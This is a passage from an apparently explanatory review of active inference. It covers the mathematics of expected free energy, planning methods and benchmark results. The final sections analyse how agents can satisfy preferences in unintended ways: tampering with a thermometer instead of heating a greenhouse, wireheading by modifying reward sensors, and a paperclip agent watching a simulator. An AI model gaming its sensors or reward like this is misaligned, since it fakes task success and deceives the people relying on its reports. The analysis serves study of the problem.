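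The justification in the last row, from the 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, assumes that at some future time the agent's states will be distributed as it prefers. But it does not support the version of expected free energy that most directly describes an agent as weighing information against reward.

It is tempting to connect the two versions by letting the target share both the likelihood P(o | s) and the posterior P(s | o) with the agent's model. Champion and colleagues prove that this goes too far. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is P(o | s) P(s) / P(o) in the model and P(o | s) C(s) / C(o) in the target. If these are equal, the likelihood cancels, which leaves

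P(s) / C(s) = P(o) / C(o)

The right-hand side does not depend on s, so P(s) and C(s) are proportional. Both sum to one, so they are identical. The agent would then want each state exactly as much as it expects it, and would have no goal to pursue. Champion and colleagues find this problem in some older derivations but not in the 2022 textbook.

### A preference that no state can satisfy

Sharing only the likelihood is safe, but it restricts what an agent can prefer to observe, as with the murky room. For example, a deer might listen for the alarm calls of birds. The birds call 70% of the time when a predator is near and 10% of the time when there is none.

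| | Predator near | No predator |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm call | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Silence | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Suppose a modeller sets C to 0.95 for silence and 0.05 for an alarm call. To find the matching preference over states, let x be the preferred probability of "no predator":

0.9x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.95

The solution is x = 1.083, which would make the preferred probability of a predator −0.083. With this A, the preferred probability of silence must be between 0.3 and 0.9.

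The modeller might try to fix this by using the nearest valid preference over states, which is 1 for "no predator" and 0 for "predator near". For a policy with a 1% chance of meeting a predator, the risk over outcomes under the original preference is 0.025 nats, but the risk over states is infinite because the deer's preference now assigns zero probability to something that might happen.

Champion and colleagues stress that an agent can still plan with preferences over either outcomes or states, as long as the modeller uses the matching formula. Problems arise when someone combines the two kinds of preference or applies a justification for one to the other. They consider preferences over states safer in this respect. However, agents built from neural networks learn their own hidden states, which may be so hard to interpret that nobody can say which ones the agent should prefer.

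### Priors that produce G

A recent line of work tries to obtain G from variational free energy by changing the model. It began with a 2025 paper by de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, refined the construction. They treat future observations, states and plans as unknowns, and multiply the agent's model by its preferences over states and by three *epistemic priors*:

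- Each plan gets a weight of exp(H[Q(s | π)]), which favours plans that keep many states open.
- Each state gets a weight of exp(−H[P(o | s)]), which favours states with unambiguous observations.
- Each pair of state and observation gets a weight that grows exponentially with what it would teach the agent about A.

The variational free energy of this enlarged model is then

F = E[G(π)] + complexity + constant

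where complexity measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from its model's predictions. A planning agent can thus minimise an ordinary-looking variational objective and still get G.

The two rooms show how this works. Suppose the agent wants food to be there with probability 0.9, knows A, and holds beliefs that match its model's predictions, so that complexity doesn't affect the choice. Each room's weight is a product of three factors:

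| Factor | Clear room | Murky room |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, exp(E[ln C(s)]) | 0.374 | 0.580 |
| Prior on the plan | 1.960 | 1.649 |
| Prior on the states | 1 | 0.570 |
| **Product** | **0.733** | **0.545** |

The agent would choose the murky room 61% of the time with the preference alone, but with the priors it chooses the clear room 57% of the time. G with risk over states gives the same result.

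This succeeds mathematically where the earlier attempts failed, but it is weak as a justification. Nuijten and colleagues say openly that they constructed the priors so that G would appear. The same method could produce almost any other score. Giving each plan an extra weight of exp(−J(π)) adds J to the objective, and J could be ambiguity or something arbitrary, such as the number of left turns. The result therefore shows that G is compatible with variational inference, but doesn't show that G follows from it.

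The priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs that inference produces, whereas a prior normally describes what an agent believed before inference. The agent therefore can't work out either one first, and has to search for priors and beliefs that are consistent with each other. In the experiments by Nuijten and colleagues, a standard optimiser reliably found such a solution.

### What type of inference is this?

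In June 2026, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, made the construction more transparent. They proved that the epistemic priors are equivalent to adding a few entropies to the variational free energy at each step:

2H[o | s, A] − H[s′ | s, a] − H[o | s]

Here s′ is the next state, a is the action that leads to it, and H[o | s] is the average uncertainty about the observation when the state is known. The first H[o | s, A] is the ambiguity, and the second minus H[o | s] is the negative of the novelty. The remaining term, −H[s′ | s, a], rewards uncertainty about the next state, which turns a plain preference for good states into risk. If the agent already knows A, the novelty is zero, leaving only the ambiguity and the reward for uncertainty about the next state.

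These terms put G into the objective, but the agent still does not plan properly. Ordinary inference treats the agent's own future actions as unknowns, like the weather. The animal choosing between the fork and the bush would treat its later turn as equally likely to be right or wrong, so it would go to the bush. Ordinary inference can also err in the opposite direction, by counting on lucky events that the agent could not bring about.

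Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2024) fix this by adding H[a | s], the agent's uncertainty about its next action in each state, to the objective as a penalty. Minimising the objective then means finding the best rule for reacting to each state, so the fork now counts as a guaranteed meal.

Nuijten and colleagues arrange the possible objectives according to what each adds to the variational free energy:

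| Objective | Added at each step |
|---|---|
| Ordinary inference, or KL control | Nothing |
| Planning for expected reward | H[a \| s] |
| Planning to minimise risk | H[a \| s] − H[s′ \| s, a] |
| Planning with G | H[a \| s] − H[s′ \| s, a] + 2H[o \| s, A] − H[o \| s] |

Their answer to the question in the title is that active inference is variational inference with both corrections, one for planning and one for G. They add that only the choice of corrections makes active inference distinctive. All four objectives can use the same model and preferences. This supports Millidge and colleagues' 2020 conclusion, since G does not simply follow from variational free energy and an agent's designer has to choose it.

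The choice also removes the usual convergence guarantees for this kind of inference, because some of the added entropies push the objective up and others push it down. Nuijten and colleagues had to slow down the updates and tune the amount of slowing by hand for each method and environment. Their agent still did better than versions without the epistemic corrections in all three test environments, where looking before acting was useful.

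## How do these agents plan, and how well do they perform?

An active inference agent uses G to compare possible futures before it acts. It can compare all of them in a small maze, but in larger problems it needs shortcuts, which can change its behaviour as much as a change to G would.

### The T-maze

The standard demonstration is the T-shaped maze that Kuhn discussed. A rat starts at the junction and has two moves, and it can't leave an arm once it enters. Cheese and a shock are equally likely to be in either arm, and the cue is at the foot of the T.

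Suppose the arms are slightly unreliable. The good arm gives cheese 90% of the time and a shock 10% of the time, and the bad arm does the reverse. The rat's log-preferences are 1 for cheese, −1 for a shock and 0 for either reading of the cue. Its first move then scores as follows:

| First move | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 0.933 | 0 | 0.933 |
| Either arm | 0.933 | 0.325 | 1.258 |

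In an arm the rat expects cheese half the time and a shock half the time. These cancel out, so the arm carries the same risk as the neutral cue. The difference in G comes entirely from ambiguity, because the cue is always right, but the rat couldn't be sure what an arm would give it even if it knew where the cheese was. The rat goes to the cue first 41% of the time with γ = 1 and 99% of the time with γ = 16. Without the ambiguity term, all three moves score 0.933 and the rat picks the cue a third of the time, however large γ is.

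This result depends on how the modeller describes the arms. If the arms were perfectly reliable, ambiguity would be zero everywhere, and the rat would learn as much from looking into one arm as from the cue. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) avoid this tie in *Active inference* by modelling both arms as a single hidden state in which the two outcomes are equally likely. The cue then yields one bit (0.69 nats) of information and the arms yield none, so an agent that plans only one step ahead still goes to the cue.

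A rat that plans both moves has another reason to read the cue, because it can then enter the better arm. If an arm gives a fresh outcome at each step, the cue's lead over the arms grows from 0.33 to 0.98 nats. Without ambiguity the lead is 0.65 nats, so this rat would still go to the cue.

*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) presents the same problem as one that confounds agents guided by expected payoff, because every sequence of moves has the same average payoff. Kuhn's objection applies here too, since the average payoffs are equal only for sequences fixed in advance.

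### A million plans

With four actions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of ten steps and about 1.1 trillion of twenty, so listing them all soon becomes impossible. A fixed sequence also can't represent a plan that depends on what the cue shows.

Sophisticated inference, the recursive scheme that solved the fork-and-bush problem, also solves this second problem. When states are hidden, the agent plans over its future beliefs, branching on each possible observation after an action.

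This makes the first problem worse. If each of four actions can lead to three observations, every step multiplies the branches by 12, and ten steps produce about 62 billion. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) describes this growth as a worse curse of dimensionality, even for fairly short horizons.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

- *Pruning.* Friston and colleagues follow only the paths that the agent considers probable enough. If two branches per step survive, ten steps leave 1,024 paths. The danger is that pruning can discard an outcome that is rare but very bad.
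- *Selective tree search.* Monte Carlo tree search samples futures and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Champion, Da Costa and Grześ (2021), in *Branching Time Active Inference*, instead treat planning as a matter of growing the model itself, one branch at a time. They relate passing G forward towards the tips of the tree to ordinary active inference, and passing it back towards the root to sophisticated inference.
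- *Dynamic programming.* The agent uses backward induction and stores the best action for each state, so it never has to list whole sequences. With 100 visible states, four actions and ten steps, it needs 4,000 evaluations.
- *Hierarchy.* *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) plans at more than one level. A successor representation records how often each state is likely to lead to each other state, so a planner can reason about distant places without simulating every step between them.

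Dynamic programming is harder when states are hidden, because the agent needs a stored value for each belief and beliefs vary continuously. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) rounds each belief to the nearest tenth for storage and interpolates between the stored values. Its agent moves on a five-by-five grid with 31 energy levels and two food sources that may be full or empty, which gives 93,775 combinations of position, energy and rounded beliefs. Ten food sources would give about 26 billion combinations of beliefs alone.

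*Message passing* lets the agent plan without listing every possible future. The agent represents the state and action at each step as linked variables, and repeatedly updates each variable using messages that summarise what its neighbours imply about it. The computation in each round grows with the number of steps, not the number of possible sequences. The results are approximate, and the messages may not converge when the objective includes the terms that produce G.

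*Neural networks* can replace the arrays when the observations are images or the states are continuous. One network can predict what an action will lead to, and another can turn an observation directly into a belief, which Friston and colleagues call amortising inference. This moves most of the computation from planning to training, but any error in the networks affects every plan.

### Is the tree itself necessary?

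Sophisticated inference is usually implemented as a tree search, so its success could come either from the tree search or from letting later actions depend on earlier outcomes. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) designed a test to separate the two. An ordinary T-maze couldn't separate them because the result of each move is known in advance.

Their Reactivity Maze has five locations in a ring, and one of two locations is the goal. A cue reveals which one, but then drops the agent at a random place in the ring. The agent also controls a knob with settings from 0 to 4. At 4, the agent's moves always work. At lower settings, a move may drop the agent into a safe sink that it can't leave, and at 0 every move does. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal with the knob at 4, −1 for ending at a wrong location with the knob at 4, 0.33 for the sink, and −0.33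 for any other ending.

Nuijten and de Vries compared six planners over 100 episodes each. All of them looked three steps ahead and replanned after every observation. Four used variational inference. Three of these could make future actions depend on future states and on the goal's location, but only one of the three had the epistemic priors that produce G. The fourth also had these priors, but its future actions had to be independent of what the agent would find. The other two planners were sophisticated inference and the standard method of scoring fixed action sequences by G.

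| Planner | Visited the cue | Best outcome | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference, no epistemic priors | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Planning for reward, no epistemic priors | 0% | 44% | −0.12 |
| Epistemic priors, actions can depend on states | 100% | 98% | 0.97 |
| Epistemic priors, actions independent of states | 100% | 1% | −0.06 |
| Fixed sequences scored by G | 55% | 12% | 0.07 |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 95% | 0.93 |

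The two successful planners performed about equally well, although only one searches a tree. The agent in the fourth row always gave up reward to read the cue but almost never benefited, because it couldn't represent "go to whichever location turns out to be right" while choosing each move. Both it and the standard planner earned less than an agent that simply walked into the sink.

This is good evidence that the tree isn't essential, at least in a maze with 70 combinations of location, knob setting and goal. Nuijten and de Vries make no claim about speed. They also didn't test a reward maximiser that plans over its future beliefs. Such an agent could value the cue for the reward it makes possible, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent needs G to solve the maze.

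Cooper and Velasquez (2026) come closer to that comparison in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*. They studied problems in which observing reduces the agent's reward but doesn't change the hidden state. In the Tiger problem, for example, an agent listens at two doors before opening one. For tasks that end in a single final choice, they proved that minimising G recursively gives the same policy as maximising reward plus information gain, with a weight of 1 on the information gain.

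On two tasks, this agent outperformed a planner that looked equally far ahead but counted only reward. On an eight-by-eight version of Tileworld, it succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the reward-only planner. On RockSample, where a rover decides which rocks are worth collecting, the information term raised the reward by 7.82 in an instance with eight rocks. A longer horizon would probably narrow these gaps, because a reward maximiser can value a series of low-penalty observations only if it plans far enough ahead to use them.

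Cooper and Velasquez say that this removes the need to tune the weight on information. However, when they varied the weight, agents with a weight of 0.5 earned the most reward in three of five environments, and agents with a weight of 1 earned the most in the other two. In one of the three, the agent with a weight of 1 explored too much. They also used the task's rewards in place of log-preferences, so the scale of the rewards still determines how much information counts.

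### Arcade games from pixels

In all these tests, the researchers gave the agent a correct model of everything except the hidden facts it had to infer. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that learns its model from the screen while it plays.

AXIOM groups pixels into objects by colour and position and sorts the objects into types. It describes their movements with a growing set of simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing. Another part of the model predicts the next pattern and reward from the agent's action, the objects' types and the distances between them. When nothing in the model fits a new frame well, AXIOM adds a component, and every 500 frames it tries to merge components. To choose a move, it simulates between 64 and 512 rollouts and scores each by its expected reward plus the information it would give about the model's parameters, a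 form of novelty.

The researchers created ten games with single-coloured shapes and allowed 10,000 steps of play in each. They compared AXIOM with BBF, one of the fastest-learning methods that does without a model of the world, and DreamerV3, which learns such a model with neural networks. The table gives total rewards, averaged over ten runs:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
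|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM had the highest average of the three methods in six games, with a very large lead in Gold and Hunt, and tied for the highest in two. It did worse than both baselines in Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues write that it matched or beat them in every game. They also confirmed that the baselines learn the games they had failed at when given more than 10,000 steps, so the comparison measures speed of learning.

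Little of that speed comes from expected free energy. With the information term removed from it, AXIOM's average score was higher in eight of the ten games, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Heins and colleagues explain that the term draws the agent to informative places where it loses points. Merging components mattered far more, since removing it cut the score from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

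AXIOM is also small, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model takes 18 milliseconds per step, and planning adds 252 to 534 milliseconds, so 10,000 steps take 45 to 92 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. BBF takes about 23 minutes and DreamerV3 nearly three hours.

### Continuous control

*JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for agents with continuous states and actions. A ball falls down the screen, and the agent slides a short bat sideways to meet it. In the easiest version, the ball drops straight down at a constant speed. In the second version, the agent has to infer the speed, and in the hardest, the ball also falls at an angle. The agent prefers a contact signal close to 1. It samples a few hundred random plans, simulates each for up to 100 steps, and carries out the first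 action of the best one.

The baseline was a script that calculates where the ball will land and moves the bat there. It tracked the ball the same way the active inference agent did. Kaul and colleagues report that the script's catch rate fell as the observations became noisier, while the active inference agent kept catching the ball if it had enough plans and a long enough horizon. They didn't compare the active inference agent with any reinforcement learning agent.

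Another version of the agent received only a 32-by-32 image, which a neural network trained beforehand on 30,000 labelled images converted into positions. With clean images, the agent caught the ball in 90% of trials in the two easier versions of the task and 67% in the hardest. When random black and white specks covered 5% of the image, the rates dropped to 39%, 27% and 12%. The planner was unchanged, but the network had been trained only with much weaker noise and gave the planner inaccurate positions.

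These main experiments didn't test curiosity, because Kaul and colleagues left out the epistemic term when the agents already knew how the ball and bat move. They included it in a separate demonstration with unknown friction, where the agent's estimate rose from 0.25 towards the true value of 0.35. They didn't show an agent without the term for comparison, so ordinary learning from the bat's movements might have produced the same result. The computation is heavy for such a simple game. At each of the 150 steps of play, the agent simulates 300 plans for 100 steps each, so one trial takes 4.5 million passes through the model.

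On harder control tasks, the strongest results come from an agent that doesn't calculate G explicitly. In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) modified a reinforcement learning algorithm that predicts the whole range of future rewards instead of only their average, adding a learned layer of uncertain internal states derived from active inference. They tested it on 19 simulated robot tasks, five of which used raw images as input. Its average rank for learning speed, where 1 is best, was 1.5 to 1.9 across the three groups of tasks, compared with 2.0 to 2.9 for the same algorithm without the added layer. The layer increased computing time by about 12%.

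Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has no explicit bonus for gaining information. Its success therefore supports an idea about compressing experience more than it supports the trade-off between risk and ambiguity. They think active inference had not previously brought major practical gains to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning.

### Staying near the food

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote asked how different agents behave when their only task is to survive. Each agent moves around a grid with a food source in two opposite corners. It loses one unit of energy per step, gains 15 when it lands on food, and dies at zero. Each source switches between full and empty with probability 0.2 per step, and the agent can see whether a source is full only when it is at that source.

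One study compared active inference with the *maximum occupancy principle*, which has an agent keep its future actions as varied as possible. Such an agent avoids death without any explicit preference for life, because a dead agent has no choices left. The active inference agent preferred all combinations of location and energy equally, except that it had a strong preference against zero energy.

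When the active inference agent followed its scores strictly, it settled at one source. At a precision of 10 it spent 99.8% of its time there and lived for 4,883 steps on average. At a precision of 0.5 it roamed over most of the grid but lived for only 539 steps. At 0.8 it lived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent, which allows a fairer comparison:

| | Active inference | Maximum occupancy |
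|---|---|---|
| Trips between the sources per 1,000 steps | 3.8 | 13.3 |
| Time spent on a food source | 41% | 26% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 22% | 42% |

A third agent maximised *empowerment*, the influence of its actions on what it will observe. It also stayed near one source. It could plan only five steps ahead, which was too few to reach the other corner.

The agent's curiosity favors staying at its current food source. Observations away from the food are pure noise, so each step there adds 0.69 nats of ambiguity. A walk to the other source takes eight moves, seven of which end away from food, for a total of about 4.9 nats. The food also keeps changing, so the agent learns something by staying. If it has just seen that its source is full, its next look there gives 0.50 nats of information. A look at the other source after a long absence gives 0.69 nats, but only once,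 at the end of the walk.

The comparison favours the maximum occupancy agent, because that agent maximises varied behaviour. The result also depends on the cost of death, which is set by hand. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100, although the active inference agent's stated preferences imply about 1,382. At the higher value, the active inference agent lived much longer and moved around even less. With low precision and a death cost of zero, it preferred being nearly dead to being well fed.

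### How far has it scaled?

The experiments differ widely in several aspects of scale, including the number of states, the richness of the observations and how much the agent has to learn for itself.

| Study | Task | Compared with | Supplied by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuijten and de Vries | Maze with 70 combinations of states | Other planners, most based on active inference | Rewards and a model complete except for the goal's location |
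| Cooper and Velasquez | Up to about 65,000 states | Reward-only planning, tuned information bonuses, a standard tree search | Full model and rewards |
| Heins and colleagues | Ten simple games from pixels | Two reinforcement learning methods | Assumptions about objects, motion and contact |
| Kaul and colleagues | One ball and one bat | A script | Laws of motion, preference for contact, pretrained network |
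| Akgül and colleagues | 19 robot-control tasks | Reinforcement learning methods | Rewards |

Agents that minimise G explicitly can handle tens of thousands of states when someone specifies the model, and can learn simple games quickly when given the right built-in assumptions. AXIOM's assumptions suit its games closely, since the same researchers designed both. When they also set by hand the distance at which objects interact in each game, the average score rose in nine out of ten games. Heins and colleagues name the hand-built assumptions as their main limitation and leave Atari games and Minecraft to future work.

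Advocates also argue that benchmarks of this kind test the wrong thing. De Vries grants that conventional designs work well in stable, narrow settings but expects active inference to do better where conditions keep changing. In a small test of this, researchers changed the shapes of the objects halfway through the game Explode, and AXIOM continued to play well. When they changed the colours, its score dipped and then recovered as it learned how the apparently new objects behaved.

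## Can an agent meet its preferences without doing what its designer wanted?

In the tests described so far, researchers chose preferences to suit the task and then measured how well the agent did. But an agent can reach a low expected free energy (G) in ways its designer never intended. It might sit still, believe its preferences are already met, interfere with its sensors, or take more control than the task needs.

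### The dark room

If agents act to avoid surprise, they seem to have no reason to leave a dark, silent room, where nothing surprising happens. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

The physicist distinguishes the entropy of the sensory input, which a dark room minimises, from the average surprise relative to the agent's model, which matters here. An animal that expects light and activity finds darkness surprising and leaves, while cave-dwelling species expect darkness and stay.

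In a discrete agent, C holds these expectations. Suppose a forest is light 90% of the time and the room is always dark. If an animal can tell light from dark perfectly, there is no ambiguity, so the expected free energy G equals the risk.

| | Dark room | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of what the animal sees | 0 | 0.325 |
| Risk if C gives 0.95 to light | 2.996 | 0.021 |
| Risk if C gives 0.95 to darkness | 0.051 | 2.376 |

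In Friston, Thornton and Clark's dialogue, the theorist objects that this makes surprise depend entirely on how the agent assigns probabilities. He imagines four surprise-minimising robots filming a football match when a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. One robot considers only the statistics of the image, finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. Another expects textured surfaces and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. A third works out that there is an elephant on the pitch and flees. The physicist replies that evolution or a designer would select the robot with the lowest average free energy. The philosopher doubts that this singles out one model, since many species live successfully in the same wood.

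*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) pressed the objection against predictive processing, the family of theories in which the brain's core aim is to minimise prediction error. Hunger doesn't explain why anyone leaves the room, because a person lying in the dark can predict that they will get hungrier and then die. The remaining explanation is that people predict they won't linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone think this is either false or trivially true, because one could explain any behaviour by saying the person predicted it. They compare it to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticised as an explanation that would fit anything.

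Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, replied that useful predictions are biased towards good outcomes. A body keeps expecting adequate blood sugar during a famine, and this expectation drives the search for food. In a rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone pointed out that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what somebody wants, so the reply reintroduces desires. They also described a person who expects to drink too much tonight and asks friends to prevent it. If predictions fulfilled themselves, this prediction would make the person drink more.

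These objections are strongest against a theory with only one kind of prediction. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, describes the theory's toolkit as having no desires, drives or reward signals. An agent with a separate C has something like desires. It can forecast that it will drink too much, give that outcome a low probability in C, and plan to avoid it. Because C acts like a set of desires, this answer to the objection about pessimism concedes the objection about desires.

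Epistemic value gives the agent a different reason to leave, which lasts only while it has something left to learn. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, argue that agents leave dark rooms because exploring reduces their uncertainty about the world. Suppose one look outside would show the animal which of two equally likely views it faces. Looking has an epistemic value of 0.69 nats, while staying in the room it already knows has none. The animal then leaves unless it prefers darkness to either view by more than two to one.

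Seth and colleagues say that the epistemic terms arise naturally from the mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with an analysis that three of the four had published a few months earlier, which found that the natural extension of variational free energy to the future has no epistemic drive.

*The Problems with Prediction* divides the dark-room problem into three concerns: whether the theory has any empirical content in its most general form, which environment an organism will move to, and why organisms explore. Prior preferences (C) explain which environment an organism will move to, and epistemic value explains at least part of why it explores. Neither gives the theory empirical content, which again depends on establishing an animal's preferences separately from its behaviour.

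An engineer can keep an agent out of dark rooms by writing a C that gives them a low probability, but the problem then becomes how to choose C. The agents that learned their preferences from experience and ended up staring at grey walls had, in effect, found their own dark room. A hand-written C can fail too. Sun and Firestone describe a "Homeostatic Room" with an intravenous drip and a thermostat. If C covers only bodily needs, an agent that has finished exploring has no reason to leave this room.

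### Believing what one wants

Preferences and beliefs are both probability distributions, so a modeller can easily use one in place of the other. The foraging animal started with a belief of 0.75 that its patch held food, and smelling nothing would have lowered this to 0.43. Suppose it used its preferences as its prior instead, with 0.9 for food. After smelling nothing, it would believe there was food with probability

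0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

With a preference of 0.99, the result would be 0.96. The more the animal wanted food, the more evidence it would need to conclude that there was none.

The standard discrete scheme avoids this because the agent uses C only to score its predictions, not to infer what is true. Changing C may change where the animal goes, but given the same observations and actions, its beliefs about the patch stay the same.

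Some robot controllers lack this separation. Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control*, studied a type of controller that puts the target position into its prior over the current state. Its belief settles at

belief = (σ_μ × reading + σ_y × target − σ_y × velocity) / (σ_μ + σ_y)

where σ_y is the variance the controller assigns to its sensor, σ_μ is the variance of its prior, and the velocity is the one it believes the joint has. In one simulation, an obstacle blocked a robot arm. The sensor on one joint read −0.355 radians and the target was −0.2. With both variances set to 1 and a believed velocity of 0.053, the belief came to −0.304. The controller thus placed a stationary joint a third of the way to its target.

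If such a controller also estimates how noisy its sensor is, it treats the gap between the reading and its biased belief as noise. It can therefore give less weight to a sensor that works perfectly.

Baioumy and colleagues removed the bias by moving the target into a separate distribution over actions. The new controller's belief is a weighted average of the reading and a prediction based on the arm's last estimated position and speed, so it no longer includes the target. Over 100 reaching tasks with random collisions, the typical error in the estimated position fell from 0.17 to 0.0005 radians. When nothing blocked the arm, however, the old controller settled in 3.7 seconds, compared with 5.2 for the new one, and ended closer to the target. They attribute the old controller's final accuracy to the way it accumulates errors over time.

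Other formulations blur the distinction between the two distributions to different degrees. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) also assumes the goal-biased generative model mentioned earlier. This model is harmless as long as the agent keeps an unbiased forecast of what each policy will do, which the paper's formulas allow. If the bias gets into the forecast, the agent's preferences will make it expect its plans to succeed.

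Control as inference produces a different kind of optimism, because it assumes success and then infers which actions led to it. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for certain and another gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. If the probability of "success" is proportional to e raised to the reward, the certain reward gets a weight of 2.72 and the gamble gets (1 + 7.39) / 2 = 4.19. The agent picks the gamble 61% of the time, although the average rewards are equal. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) calls the method inherently risk-seeking for this reason.

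Van de Cruys and colleagues go furthest in merging goals and beliefs, since they see no essential difference between them. In their example, a child who sees herself as a maths whiz discovers that she isn't very good at maths and updates her expectation, which turns something like a goal into something like a belief. On their account, an agent's confidence that it can bring about an outcome helps determine whether it acts or changes its mind.

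The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that efficient action requires tracking both the actual state and the goal state. Someone reaching for a slice of pizza needs to know where their hand is and where it should go. A single distribution over the hand's present position can't represent both, as the blocked robot arm shows. The agent still needs two distributions even if confidence decides which one gives way.

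### Changing the reading instead of the world

C can refer to the wrong thing even when it is kept separate from beliefs. Suppose an agent looks after a cold greenhouse and sees only a thermometer that reads "warm" or "cold" and is right 95% of the time. C assigns a probability of 0.99 to "warm" and 0.01 to "cold". The agent can turn on a heater, which warms the greenhouse 90% of the time, or strap a heat pad to the thermometer, which leaves the greenhouse cold but always produces the reading "warm".

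With the heater, the probability of reading "warm" is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

| | Heater | Heat pad |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the greenhouse is warm | 0.90 | 0 |
| Probability of reading "warm" | 0.86 | 1 |
| Risk | 0.248 | 0.010 |
| Ambiguity | 0.199 | 0 |
| **G** | **0.447** | **0.010** |

The agent chooses the heat pad 61% of the time with γ = 1 and 99% with γ = 10. Its model correctly predicts that the greenhouse will stay cold, but its preferences are about the thermometer reading.

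Curiosity favors the heater over the pad, because a thermometer that always reads "warm" gives no information, while reading the thermometer after using the heater gives 0.206 nats. The agent therefore chooses the heater only if it prefers "warm" to "cold" by less than about 4.4 to 1, and tampers if its preference is stronger.

AI safety researchers use the term *wireheading* for an agent taking control of its own reward signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) represents this with a "self-delusion function", which maps the reward that a human judge gives to the reward that the agent observes. For example, if the agent alters its reward sensor to always report 1, the function maps every reward from the judge to 1. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later reward reads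 as about 10¹⁶, far more than it could earn by playing normally.

An active inference agent has less to gain, because tampering can at best reduce its G to zero. If the thermometer were perfect and the heater worked 99% of the time, the heater would match C exactly and have a G of zero, slightly better than the pad. But bounded preferences don't remove the incentive to tamper when doing the task properly is unreliable. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) examines wireheading in reinforcement learning agents whose rewards are bounded in a similar way, like those of a body regulating itself within a healthy range. It compares tampering to changing the channel on a noisy television, which a curious agent could do in an earlier experiment. In both cases, the agent controls a source of reward that doesn't help with the task.

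### Would preferences over hidden states help?

The obvious remedy is to define the agent's preferences over the greenhouse's actual temperature rather than the thermometer reading. If C gives 0.99 to a warm greenhouse and 0.01 to a cold one, the heater has a risk of 0.144 and an ambiguity of 0.199, for a G of 0.343. The heat pad now has a G of −ln 0.01 = 4.605, because the agent is certain that the greenhouse will stay cold. The agent chooses the heater 99% of the time, even with γ = 1.

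This works because the agent's model includes the pad's ability to make the thermometer read "warm" without warming the greenhouse. If the model left that out, the agent would have to learn what the pad does from experience. The thermometer reads "warm" every time the agent uses the pad. Since the thermometer is still 95% reliable according to the agent's A, the agent concludes that the greenhouse has probably warmed up, and with repetition it comes to believe that the pad almost always warms the greenhouse. If it comes to predict a warm greenhouse with probability 0.99, the pad's risk is zero and its G is just the ambiguity of 0.199, lower than the heater's 0.343. The agent then chooses the pad 54% of the time with γ = 1 and 81% with γ = 10.

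Preferences over hidden states prevent deliberate tampering by an agent with a correct model, but an agent with an incorrect model can still behave the same way by mistake. The designer has to make sure that the agent's "warm greenhouse" state corresponds to the actual greenhouse being warm, which is difficult if a neural network has learned the hidden states.

A camera pointed at the plants and a thermometer with its own power supply would give the agent more evidence. After using the pad, the agent could notice that the thermometer reading doesn't match the condition of the plants, but only if its model allows for a faulty thermometer.

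### Can conflicting preferences prevent tampering?

The January 2026 LessWrong post questioning why active inference agents never update their preferences was mainly about this kind of failure. Its author imagines an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible but represents this goal as observing them. The agent could connect its sensors to a cheap simulator and watch endless simulated paperclips. The author doubts that evolved preferences alone prevent this, given how unsettled people's wants are.

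The post proposes that inconsistency offers some protection. In its example, Alice wants to see herself as successful, so she applies to a university that is sure to accept her. She also feels guilty, because a friend might think less of her for avoiding a better university, and the guilt may push her to apply to the better one. The post suggests modelling such a person as drawing one of several sets of preferences for each action.

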